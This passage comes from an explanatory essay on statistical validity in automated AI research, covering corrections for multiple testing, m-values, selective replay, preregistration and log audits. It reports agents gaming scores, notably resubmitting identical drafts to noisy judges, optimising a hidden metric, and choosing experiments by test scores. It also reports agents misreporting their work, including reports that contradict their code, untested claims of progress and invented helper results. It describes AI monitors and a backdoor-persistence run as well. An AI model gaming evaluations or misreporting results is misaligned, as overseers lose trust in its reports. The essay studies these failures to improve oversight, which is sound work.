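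E-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and guessing too high makes the test stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number that the agent actually tested. This is normally unsafe, because the agent could base that number on how lucky its earlier results were. In the main version of DISCO, the part of the agent that picks the next hypothesis never sees the target model's answers. It sees only the wording of earlier hypotheses, how often each was tested, and a coarse band for its e-value. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods at the same 10% target.

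Some individual tasks exceeded the target under plain e-BH, possibly because the agents proposed hypotheses that were too vague to test properly. Madras and colleagues leave open how to handle agents that reuse data or reword a hypothesis midway, which research agents do constantly.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

Research agents often apply a Bonferroni or Holm correction to their results without being asked. This would work if the list of tests had been fixed before the agent saw the data and included everything it might have reported. In the artificial employment trial, for example, the researchers could have listed the 18 combinations of outcome and date and required a p-value below 0.05/18 = 0.0028. The correction would then have been valid however the agent searched the list.

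Agents instead count only the tests they ran. In the earlier example with English and Chinese prompts, the agent would count one test and make no correction, but a valid correction also has to cover the test it would have run if the data had been different.

Gunsilius and colleagues show how arbitrary the count of analyses can be. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and correcting for them with Holm's method raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. When they reran Sol on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. At least a quarter of the reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, which means the original list was too short for a valid correction. Sol chose 129 different analyses across the reruns, but correcting for just 38 would raise the p-value to 1.

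Agents are also inconsistent about whether they correct. On 49 artificial data sets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but in 40 runs it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it made no correction. In the employment trial with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings. Depending on the model, the opening of the report gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

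Two methods from 2026 try to avoid counting tests. Both use a program to rerun the agent. One measures how unusual a result is among the possible analyses, and the other measures how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues define the m-value as the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines new analyses. They estimate it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

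1. Start with a data set, a question and the reported result.
2. Have a language model write descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
3. Run many agents under each description and log every analysis they try.
4. Have a separate AI model review the analyses and discard those with major errors.
5. Find the share of the remaining results that are at least as high as the reported one, and the share that are at least as low. The m-value is twice the smaller share.

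For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 were usable. The whole set cost about $100 and can be reused for every reported claim about that question. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty for this question than the limited sample did.

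Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Rebuilding the agents' set with a different AI model left 93% of the analyses on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

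They read this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and some of these may look extreme only for that reason.

The m-value's main assumption is that the agents' analyses represent what a reasonable researcher might have done. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look ordinary without changing the data or the result. A typical result can also be wrong if most analysts make the same mistake, in which case an unusual result may come from the one analyst who avoided it.

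The m-value can also miss selection altogether. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for Luna's finding on support for the unemployed, yet Luna's reruns showed that its choice had depended a good deal on the p-value. The result didn't stand out because agents with different assigned beliefs had tried similar analyses.

### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues' method uses such reruns to correct the p-value for this dependence. It needs the original prompt, the data, the same agent with the same settings, and the program the agent wrote for its final analysis. It works as follows:

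1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the full size, without repeating any observation.
2. Run the agent's finished program on each subsample. This takes little time, because the agent isn't involved.
3. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the one originally reported, and unfavourable ones.
4. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from each group, and let it choose its own analysis.
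5. Show it the original analysis and ask whether its own is the same.
6. Calculate the corrected p-value.

If p is the reported p-value, f the share of favourable reruns that chose the original analysis, and u the share of unfavourable ones that did, the corrected p-value is

p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × u)

If f and u are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. For Luna's immigration finding, p was 0.0123, f was 79/500 and u was 32/500, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.030, still significant. In the minimum-wage task, Luna's p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, but the upper confidence limit on the corrected value was 0.052, so the stricter test that Gunsilius and colleagues recommend no longer rejected the null hypothesis.

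They measured how well the correction works on data with no real effects:

| Data | False positives as reported | After replay | Reruns per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial employment trial | 98% | 2.0% | 240 |
| Artificial employment trial | 98% | 5.1% | 640 |
| Three real experiments with no effect | 97% | 5.9% | 240 |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no information about how the agent searches, but replay misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, and replay confirmed 49.5% of Luna's findings. For a 9.6-point effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. In 19 of the 99 trials with no effect, Luna did not choose its original analysis in any rerun, so replay gave no estimate and treated the result as not significant.

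The reruns account for nearly all of the cost. At $1.68 per run, as in Miao and colleagues' experiments, 240 reruns would cost about $400 and 640 about $1,075. Longer projects would cost far more. For example, replaying one 48-hour alignment run 240 times would take 11,520 hours of running time.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The finished program must give a valid p-value for an analysis fixed in advance, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. The agent must also return to the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a prompt like "find me something interesting", and it must behave similarly on small subsamples and on the full data. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which excludes time series.

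Replay also assumes that nobody changed the prompt in response to the data. Chanin, for example, read Claude's reports and edited its list of ideas between sprints. If he had seen different results, he would have written different instructions, and Claude would have made different choices. A full replay would require Chanin to redo his edits on new data without remembering the first run, which he can't do. Rerunning only the part after his last edit would treat his final instructions as independent of the results, and would probably make the correction too small.

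Replay is therefore most useful for short, fully automated analyses of data that nobody can collect again, such as records of a past incident. When new data is available, testing the finished analysis on it is simpler and more powerful. Testing on new data detected the 6.2-point effect 68% of the time, compared with 49.5% for replay.

### The case against routine adjustment

Some researchers think most of these corrections do more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). The corrections guard against the possibility that every association in the data is due to chance, which Rothman thought scientists seldom have reason to take seriously. They also cause scientists to miss real effects, and he preferred that scientists follow some false leads instead. A related complaint is that the evidence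 for one method shouldn't become weaker because the agent also tested 199 others.

The first part of this argument is strong for exploratory work. In the 200-hypothesis run, Bonferroni correction would discard 12 of the 16 true effects the agent found, whereas a second experiment on each of the 25 positives would remove most of the false ones. The argument is stronger still when testing for harm. If an agent checks a new model for ten dangerous behaviours and gets a p-value of 0.012 for deception, the result would not be significant after Bonferroni correction, but ignoring a real warning would be much worse than investigating a false one.

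Greenland and Robins replied in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991). They agreed with Rothman if the only aim is to report and interpret the data, provided that researchers also stop interpreting p-values as error rates, as they usually do. But people often have to make decisions based on a whole set of results, and then an adjustment can help. They recommended moving each estimate towards the group average, and moving it further when the estimates are noisy. On the leaderboard described earlier, where true differences and chance errors were equally large, this would correctly halve the winner's six-point lead.

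The complaint about the other 199 tests depends on readers seeing all 200 results. If the agent reports only the best one, the other tests matter because they helped determine which result readers see. If the agent would have reported the same analysis whatever the data showed, the result needs no adjustment for selection, however many other tests the agent ran. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results in the minimum-wage task, but its choice didn't depend on them, so selective replay leaves its p-value essentially unchanged.

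## Fixing the plan before the results are seen

A correction for multiplicity has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, and nobody can list them all afterwards. Researchers can avoid the problem by committing to one analysis before they see any data. Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated record that nobody can edit later. Someone testing whether a training method makes a model more honest would record the benchmark, the number of training seeds, the rule for discarding malformed answers and the statistical test before training the model.

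The more choices a plan settles in advance, the more it helps. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, leaving four common choices open at once raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. A plan that settles all four brings the rate back to 5%, but one that says only "we will test whether the method improves honesty" leaves it at 61%.

Preregistration also does nothing about results that never appear in print. A researcher can follow the plan, find no effect and leave the study in a drawer, or a journal can turn it down. Registered Reports deal with this by moving the journal's decision forward. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. It works as follows:

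1. The researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data.
2. Reviewers and an editor judge whether the study could answer a question worth asking.
3. If so, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are, provided the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers run the study. They may make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but they are free to add exploratory analyses.

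| Choice | Vague registration | Detailed plan | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome is the main one | Often open | Fixed | Fixed |
| Exclusions, stopping point, statistical model | Open | Fixed | Fixed, after outside review |
| Later changes to the plan | Up to the researcher | Up to the researcher, who should disclose them | Up to the editor |
| Whether anyone publishes the result | Open | Open | Settled before the results exist |

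### Heart trials before and after registration

Striking evidence for registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, which requires investigators to name their primary outcome in advance.

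Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

That makes registration a plausible cause, but the comparison can't establish it, because every trial after 2000 was registered and none before 2000 was. Anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, since hiding failures would have made the later results look better. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and the institute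 had become more involved in designing the trials.

The outcomes being measured had also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 early trials measured success by something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are often easier to improve than survival. But this change can't fully explain the drop in trials finding a benefit, because the drop is just as steep among those that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Of these, 7 of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

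### Comparing registered and ordinary studies in psychology

Psychologists have compared studies from the same period, which avoids the problem of changes over time but introduces other problems. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Many early Registered Reports repeated older studies, which might have made failures more common, but according to the paper's preprint, leaving out direct replications only raises the 44% to 50%.

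Psychologists are unlikely to be right about 96% of their hypotheses, so the ordinary papers must be leaving out a good deal. The 44% is harder to interpret, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they have doubts about. The format also combines a fixed plan, outside review of that plan and guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the plan.

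van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to isolate the plan by leaving out Registered Reports. They matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller with preregistration, but the difference was not significant. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results, but it didn't find either.

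The comparison may have missed a real difference. For the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only the results that tested registered hypotheses. The other studies had no such list, so they counted nearly every result in the results section. Minor results are less likely to be positive, so including them probably lowered the share of positive results for the ordinary studies. Two earlier comparisons, which mixed Registered Reports with other preregistered studies, found a lower share of positive results in the registered studies (64% against 79% in one, and 48% against 66% in the other).

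Preregistered studies did differ in their planning. Researchers had calculated statistical power in advance in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample size was 216, compared with 116. But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so van den Akker and colleagues warn against causal claims. An experiment that randomly assigned human researchers to preregister or not would show whether preregistration itself improves their planning. A developer could cheaply run the same experiment with research agents.

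### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

One likely reason for the mixed results is that many registrations commit the researcher to very little. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* examined this in economics, where a registration need not include an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials, but only 44 of the registrations came with a detailed plan.

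Brodeur and colleagues checked whether more results fell just past the 5% threshold for significance than just short of it. Such an excess would appear if researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold, or if journals rejected results that fell short. The excess was about the same in registered and unregistered trials, but smaller in trials with a detailed plan.

The method can't separate researchers' choices from journals' choices, and it misses any selection that takes a result well past the threshold. It also counts a trial as registered if the entry was made before the trial ended, when some researchers could already have seen early data. Brodeur and colleagues add that the link between plans and cleaner results might weaken if journals made plans compulsory, because reluctant researchers would then write them too. They wrote a plan for their own study before analysing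 anything, but they call the study exploratory because they can't prove when they wrote it.

Even a detailed plan only helps if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did this for the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They began with 38 plans and had to drop 11, because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis. In the remaining 27 studies:

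- 2 followed the plan completely;
- 1 departed from it and disclosed every change;
- 24 departed from it in at least one way that the paper didn't fully disclose.

The undisclosed changes mostly concerned choices that can produce false positives. They affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the rules for excluding data in 12 and the sample size in 5. Some changes were harmless: one team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. Others may have improved the study, since a researcher who finds that the planned test doesn't suit the data should use a better one. But a reader who saw the badge and didn't open the plan would have assumed the analysis was the registered one.

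These were early attempts, and nobody had reviewed the plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found that 28% of a small sample had no undisclosed changes, which is only slightly better.

### A template for experiments on AI models

Experiments on AI models need longer plans because they involve choices that a psychologist never faces. Vaccaro demonstrated this with the anchoring experiments described earlier. The 2,430 versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means the anchor had no effect, people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1.

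Some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Vaccaro takes no position on whether language models show anchoring in general.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record their setup in advance:

| Field | What the researcher records | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the access date or a fingerprint of the file | Switching models after a disappointing result |
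| Settings | Randomness of the answers, length limits, time limits, retries | Giving one condition more room to think |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word | Rewording until the effect appears |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis | Passing off the best of fifteen prompts as the first |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and malformed answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
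| Judge model | The version and prompt of any AI model that grades answers, and what happens if graders disagree | Changing the grader until the scores improve |
| Robustness checks | Every model and prompt variant, all of which the paper must report | Testing six models and showing three |

The plan can include decisions that depend on early results, as long as it gives the rule for making them. For example, a researcher may write that if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, each prompt will get 500 more tokens of context. The researcher also states that data collection hasn't started.

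Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try.

Anyone who suspects a lucky result can repeat the experiment for another dollar. But repetition doesn't help if the researcher chose an unusual setup. If a model shows anchoring with only one prompt out of fifty, and the researcher reports that prompt, the effect will reappear every time. Publishing the code doesn't help either, because it lets others repeat the chosen version without showing them the other 49.

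Registering a single setup in advance doesn't make it typical, as Vaccaro acknowledges. The best remedy is to register a set of models and prompts, along with the rule for combining their results. If the researcher had registered all fifty prompts and their average, the one exception would have made little difference.

When a study is quick to run, a researcher can run all of it in an afternoon, see what works, and register it the next morning as if nothing had happened. The template can't prevent this. The declaration and the pilot history mean that the researcher would have to lie, which will deter many people, but a reader can't check either one.

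### A registry for AI safety experiments

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* sketches a version of Registered Reports for AI safety. Researchers would submit their protocols to a registry linked to a journal that welcomes negative results, and the journal would ideally guarantee publication whatever the results. Others could then avoid repeating failed ideas. The post also suggests that automated researchers could read thousands of small negative results, far more than a person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

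The post itself concludes that the registry probably isn't a very good idea, given the resources it would take and its chances of success. Writing up failures takes time, and the people best able to review them have more useful work to do. Much safety work is private. A registry might also draw attention to dangerous research, and even omitting that research could leave a noticeable gap that shows newcomers where to look. The post suggests cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

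Research agents already write a report on every attempt, so writing up failures now takes almost no extra work. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a developer could keep its plans private and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Outsiders would know how many plans existed, and the developer could later prove what any of them contained.

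The post points out that a failed attempt is hardly any evidence against an idea unless the researcher carried it out competently. Claude's sprint with the bug tested nothing but reported a failure, so it would have entered such a registry as a negative result. A registry of agents' failures would need some check that the code did what the plan described.

### Plans that software enforces

Anthropic's August 2026 program had a check of this kind. Chen and colleagues made each agent document a method before training it, and software enforced the order of events:

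1. The agent writes a "mini-paper" with no results. It gives the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings.
2. One AI monitor reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if they differ materially, or if the mini-paper omits something that a reader would need to reproduce the run.
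3. The system freezes the mini-paper under a permanent identifier. Approval covers only that exact version of the code, so any edit requires a new approval, and the evaluator refuses to score unapproved code.
4. When the score arrives, the system publishes it with the original text, word for word.

This addresses two weaknesses of preregistration by people. An agent can't register a method after seeing its score, because the evaluator doesn't produce a score until the mini-paper is frozen. It also can't quietly depart from the plan, as the researchers did in 24 of the 27 psychology studies, unless the monitor misses the change. The monitor that looks for shortcuts runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may overlook some of the same things.

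Freezing the text mainly prevents an agent from rewriting its rationale. In one example, the mini-paper explains that models give in to users because their training rewards agreement. It proposes training the model to prefer answers that hold a correct position under pressure, and predicts that this will carry over to new questions. If the score then rose for some other reason, the agent couldn't later claim to have predicted that reason. However, the example doesn't name a score that would count as failure, so almost any improvement would seem to fit the prediction.

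Freezing the plans also does not correct for the number of methods tried. The agents tried about 150 per alignment failure, each with its own frozen mini-paper, and the researchers reported one winner. Even if that method had won by luck, someone who read only its mini-paper would see a dated explanation followed by a high score, which looks just like a successful prediction.

The later plans weren't independent of the data either. Agents read the leaderboard before proposing each method, so they wrote the hundredth mini-paper before its method was scored but after 99 others had been scored on the same benchmarks.

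A plan for the winner therefore has to cover the whole search. Before the run starts, someone must fix how long it will last, how to pick the winner and which untouched test to use to decide whether the winner works. The individual mini-papers are still useful because they give a complete count of the methods that agents submitted for scoring. As the previous section showed, agents can't be relied on to produce that count themselves.

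### Do plans get in the way of discovery?

Critics worry that researchers tied to a plan will ignore surprises. Vaccaro answers that a plan doesn't forbid unplanned analyses, as long as the researcher labels them, and that a surprise becomes more convincing if it holds up in a second, registered study. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They found the Registered Reports more rigorous and no less novel or creative. The raters could judge only finished papers, not ideas that people dropped because the format didn't suit them.

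Registered Reports suit some research badly. Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* mentions studies prompted by a fire or a flood, which can't wait for reviewers. A safety team that has just found a deployed model misbehaving can't wait either. Writing a plan without journal review takes much less time, but researchers in a survey cited by Lakens (2025) still named time as the main barrier to preregistering. An agent can write a plan in minutes, so time is only a minor barrier for automated programs.

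*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) raises a deeper objection. It rejects both some advocates' claim that preregistration solves statistical problems such as the familywise error rate and others' more modest claim that it makes people think harder about their work. Szollosi and colleagues argue that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that fixing the analysis in advance won't improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead anyone to a better theory.

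In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues defend preregistration on narrower grounds. They argue that it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice and makes clear which analyses were planned, and they accept that doing it well takes practice. This limited defence seems right. Szollosi and colleagues hold that theories should determine which comparisons to make, but a theory that specific would leave few choices open. Alignment research has no theory that specifies which honesty benchmark an agent should use or how many training steps it should take, so the agent has to choose, and without a plan it can choose after seeing the scores.

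However, Szollosi and colleagues have the stronger case on bad measures. An agent could register one of the faulty measures that Chanin found, follow the plan exactly, report every result and still reach the wrong conclusion about which autoencoder is best. Strict rules might even make things worse if they discouraged the agent from changing a measure it noticed was faulty. A good plan would therefore include an initial test of the measure on a case where the right answer is known, as Chanin did, and specify what the agent will do if the measure fails.

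## What can be learned from reading the logs

A research log shows what an agent actually did, which may differ from what it intended in its frozen plan. Human researchers' logs usually have gaps. A psychologist who drops a measure or abandons a study may keep no record of it, so outsiders can only guess how many attempts came before a published result. The software that runs a research agent can save every command, output and failed attempt with almost no extra effort. A reader can then check the reported result against everything the agent tried, if they understand the log well enough to find errors.

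### Checking a paper against its log

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much reading the log adds. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on results from its training data. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a hidden rule labels a row of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

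Luo and colleagues then tested for four pitfalls:

- **Cherry-picked benchmarks.** They offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names and asked the systems to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 18% of its choices from the easiest group, but 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.
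- **Data leakage.** They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a score well above 80% or 70% would suggest that a system had used the test answers. Neither system did. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three runs, after replacing the data or using only part of it, and its papers didn't always mention this.
- **Metric misuse.** They defined two equally valid measures and added noise that lowered one of them. Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other would have looked better.
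- **Selection on test results.** They took five finished experiments per project and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 now chose that experiment 49% of the time, though it had never done so before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Finally, they gave a separate AI model 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which contained it, and asked which ones did:

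| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picked benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **Overall** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance, which suggests that ordinary peer review is not a reliable way to catch such errors. The 74% figure includes errors that the researchers inserted by hand, because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

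Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a pitfall, the model would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be right. A project without a flag would have about a 3% chance of containing the pitfall. The flags are therefore a reasonable way to choose which logs to read first, but too many would be wrong to rely on them when deciding which results to reject.

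### Errors that are already in the files

A larger audit suggests that agents often produce evidence that contradicts their own claims. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs by eight agents on 100 tasks drawn from published science. An AI judge examined each run's code, logs, data and final report, and found that in 72% of runs the report described a method the code didn't carry out. The agent had written both files but never compared them. Ríos-García and colleagues give a smaller example from chemistry, in which an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, then guessed without consulting the list.

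The most common failure, seen in 82.5% of the 800 runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw during its self-review but reported its conclusion unrevised. If that figure is roughly right, many errors survive because nothing forces the agent to act on what it finds. Fei and colleagues suggest that the system could reject a report until either the result or the claim changes.

Human experts labelled 50 of the runs, and the judge found 81% of the failures they identified. A model given only the transcript found 64%, but the judge also had a detailed rubric and could run code, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning, including the one behind the 82.5% figure.

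Some errors are easy to miss even when reading the code. One task required a search for the setting that minimises errors in a quantum computer. The agent's program contained a real search, but it ran only if someone turned on a switch. Otherwise the program returned a stored answer, as the agent openly explained in a code comment. The grader never turned on the switch. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to trace which part of the program ran, not just confirm that the search existed.

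Reading the logs can also keep researchers from wrongly rejecting a good idea. For *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took the code of five published papers, removed each paper's own method, and asked agents to beat the methods that remained. An agent running on GPT-5, a model from 2025, managed this in 1 of 15 runs. In an additional run, the researchers told the agent the main idea behind one of the missing methods: train partly on synthetic experience from a generative model. The agent scored about 71, while the published method had scored about 4,100. The log showed that the store of synthetic experience was empty at every checkpoint, so the agent had never tested the idea. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the idea didn't work. Claude's sprint with the bug, described earlier, involved the same kind of error.

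The agent didn't mention this in its commentary. It predicted that returns "should improve substantially" when they were near zero, and later wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made each statement after changing the code or launching a job, without testing whether the change had helped. Agents tended to blame poor results on the settings or too little training, and seldom questioned the method. In another run, a training job crashed and the timestamp on its log file didn't change for hours. The agent checked the file at least six times and noticed the timestamp, but decided that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting.

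*Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that made a similar mistake. The system announced that a model was learning, citing a fall in training loss from 0.37 to 0.09, but the model still failed every attempt at the actual task. In all these cases, the raw outputs were accurate and the agent's account of them was wrong. An auditor should therefore start from the outputs and check the agent's summaries against them.

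### Two research projects in detail

Logs can also help explain why a project failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and its authors grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble what it was built for.

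Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without help. But one reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed.

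Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failure modes:

1. **Poor judgement about what good research requires.** The agents used small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented negative results from weak tests as findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to flaws in the design.** When reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents narrowed the claim or added caveats.
3. **Failure to start again.** One agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
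4. **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

A finished paper would show almost no sign of the third and fourth. Its readers would see a negative result but wouldn't know how quickly the agent had given up on the alternatives.

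AI models also reviewed the agents' work throughout the project. They raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and across fifteen rounds of revision the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents treated both as similarly important. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how discerning the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

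The people who read the logs found no significant cheating. In five cases, a helper agent misreported or invented a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The absence of significant cheating is some evidence against the idea that log readers see only what they expect, because 7 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted cherry-picking. However, one expert reviewer wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both assessments could be right, because the log readers were looking for hidden or misrepresented results, and an agent can honestly report an analysis that it chose after seeing the data.

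A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although that agent overspent early and used up its model budget in about two days. The evidence still comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The logs show when an agent stopped exploring but don't establish why, and the collaborators disagree about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early beliefs.

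### Three alignment runs

In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three automated runs on alignment topics. In its standard setup, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and produce a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scores every submission, and the scores appear on a leaderboard. The agents can read one another's work.

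In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing item. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. A closer look found three problems that the researcher had missed. One agent had ended its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising directly for the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. The team didn't think these problems had spoiled the run.

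In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor that would survive further training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The agents' earliest methods reached the maximum score, so they designed harder tests and eventually found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. The team considers this its best run and thinks the agents did better because they couldn't pursue a higher score. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task. The agents were also choosing their own measures, which gives them more researcher degrees of freedom and makes outside checking more important.

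Checking was hard because the agents' language became less readable as the run went on. One late submission's title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The phrase probably had a definite meaning, but a person who hadn't followed the previous hundred submissions would struggle to work it out.

In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and AI judges scored each draft. The agents soon found that the same text could get 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they began resubmitting identical drafts to try to get a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, adjusted the scoring, and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The team acknowledges that the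 instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

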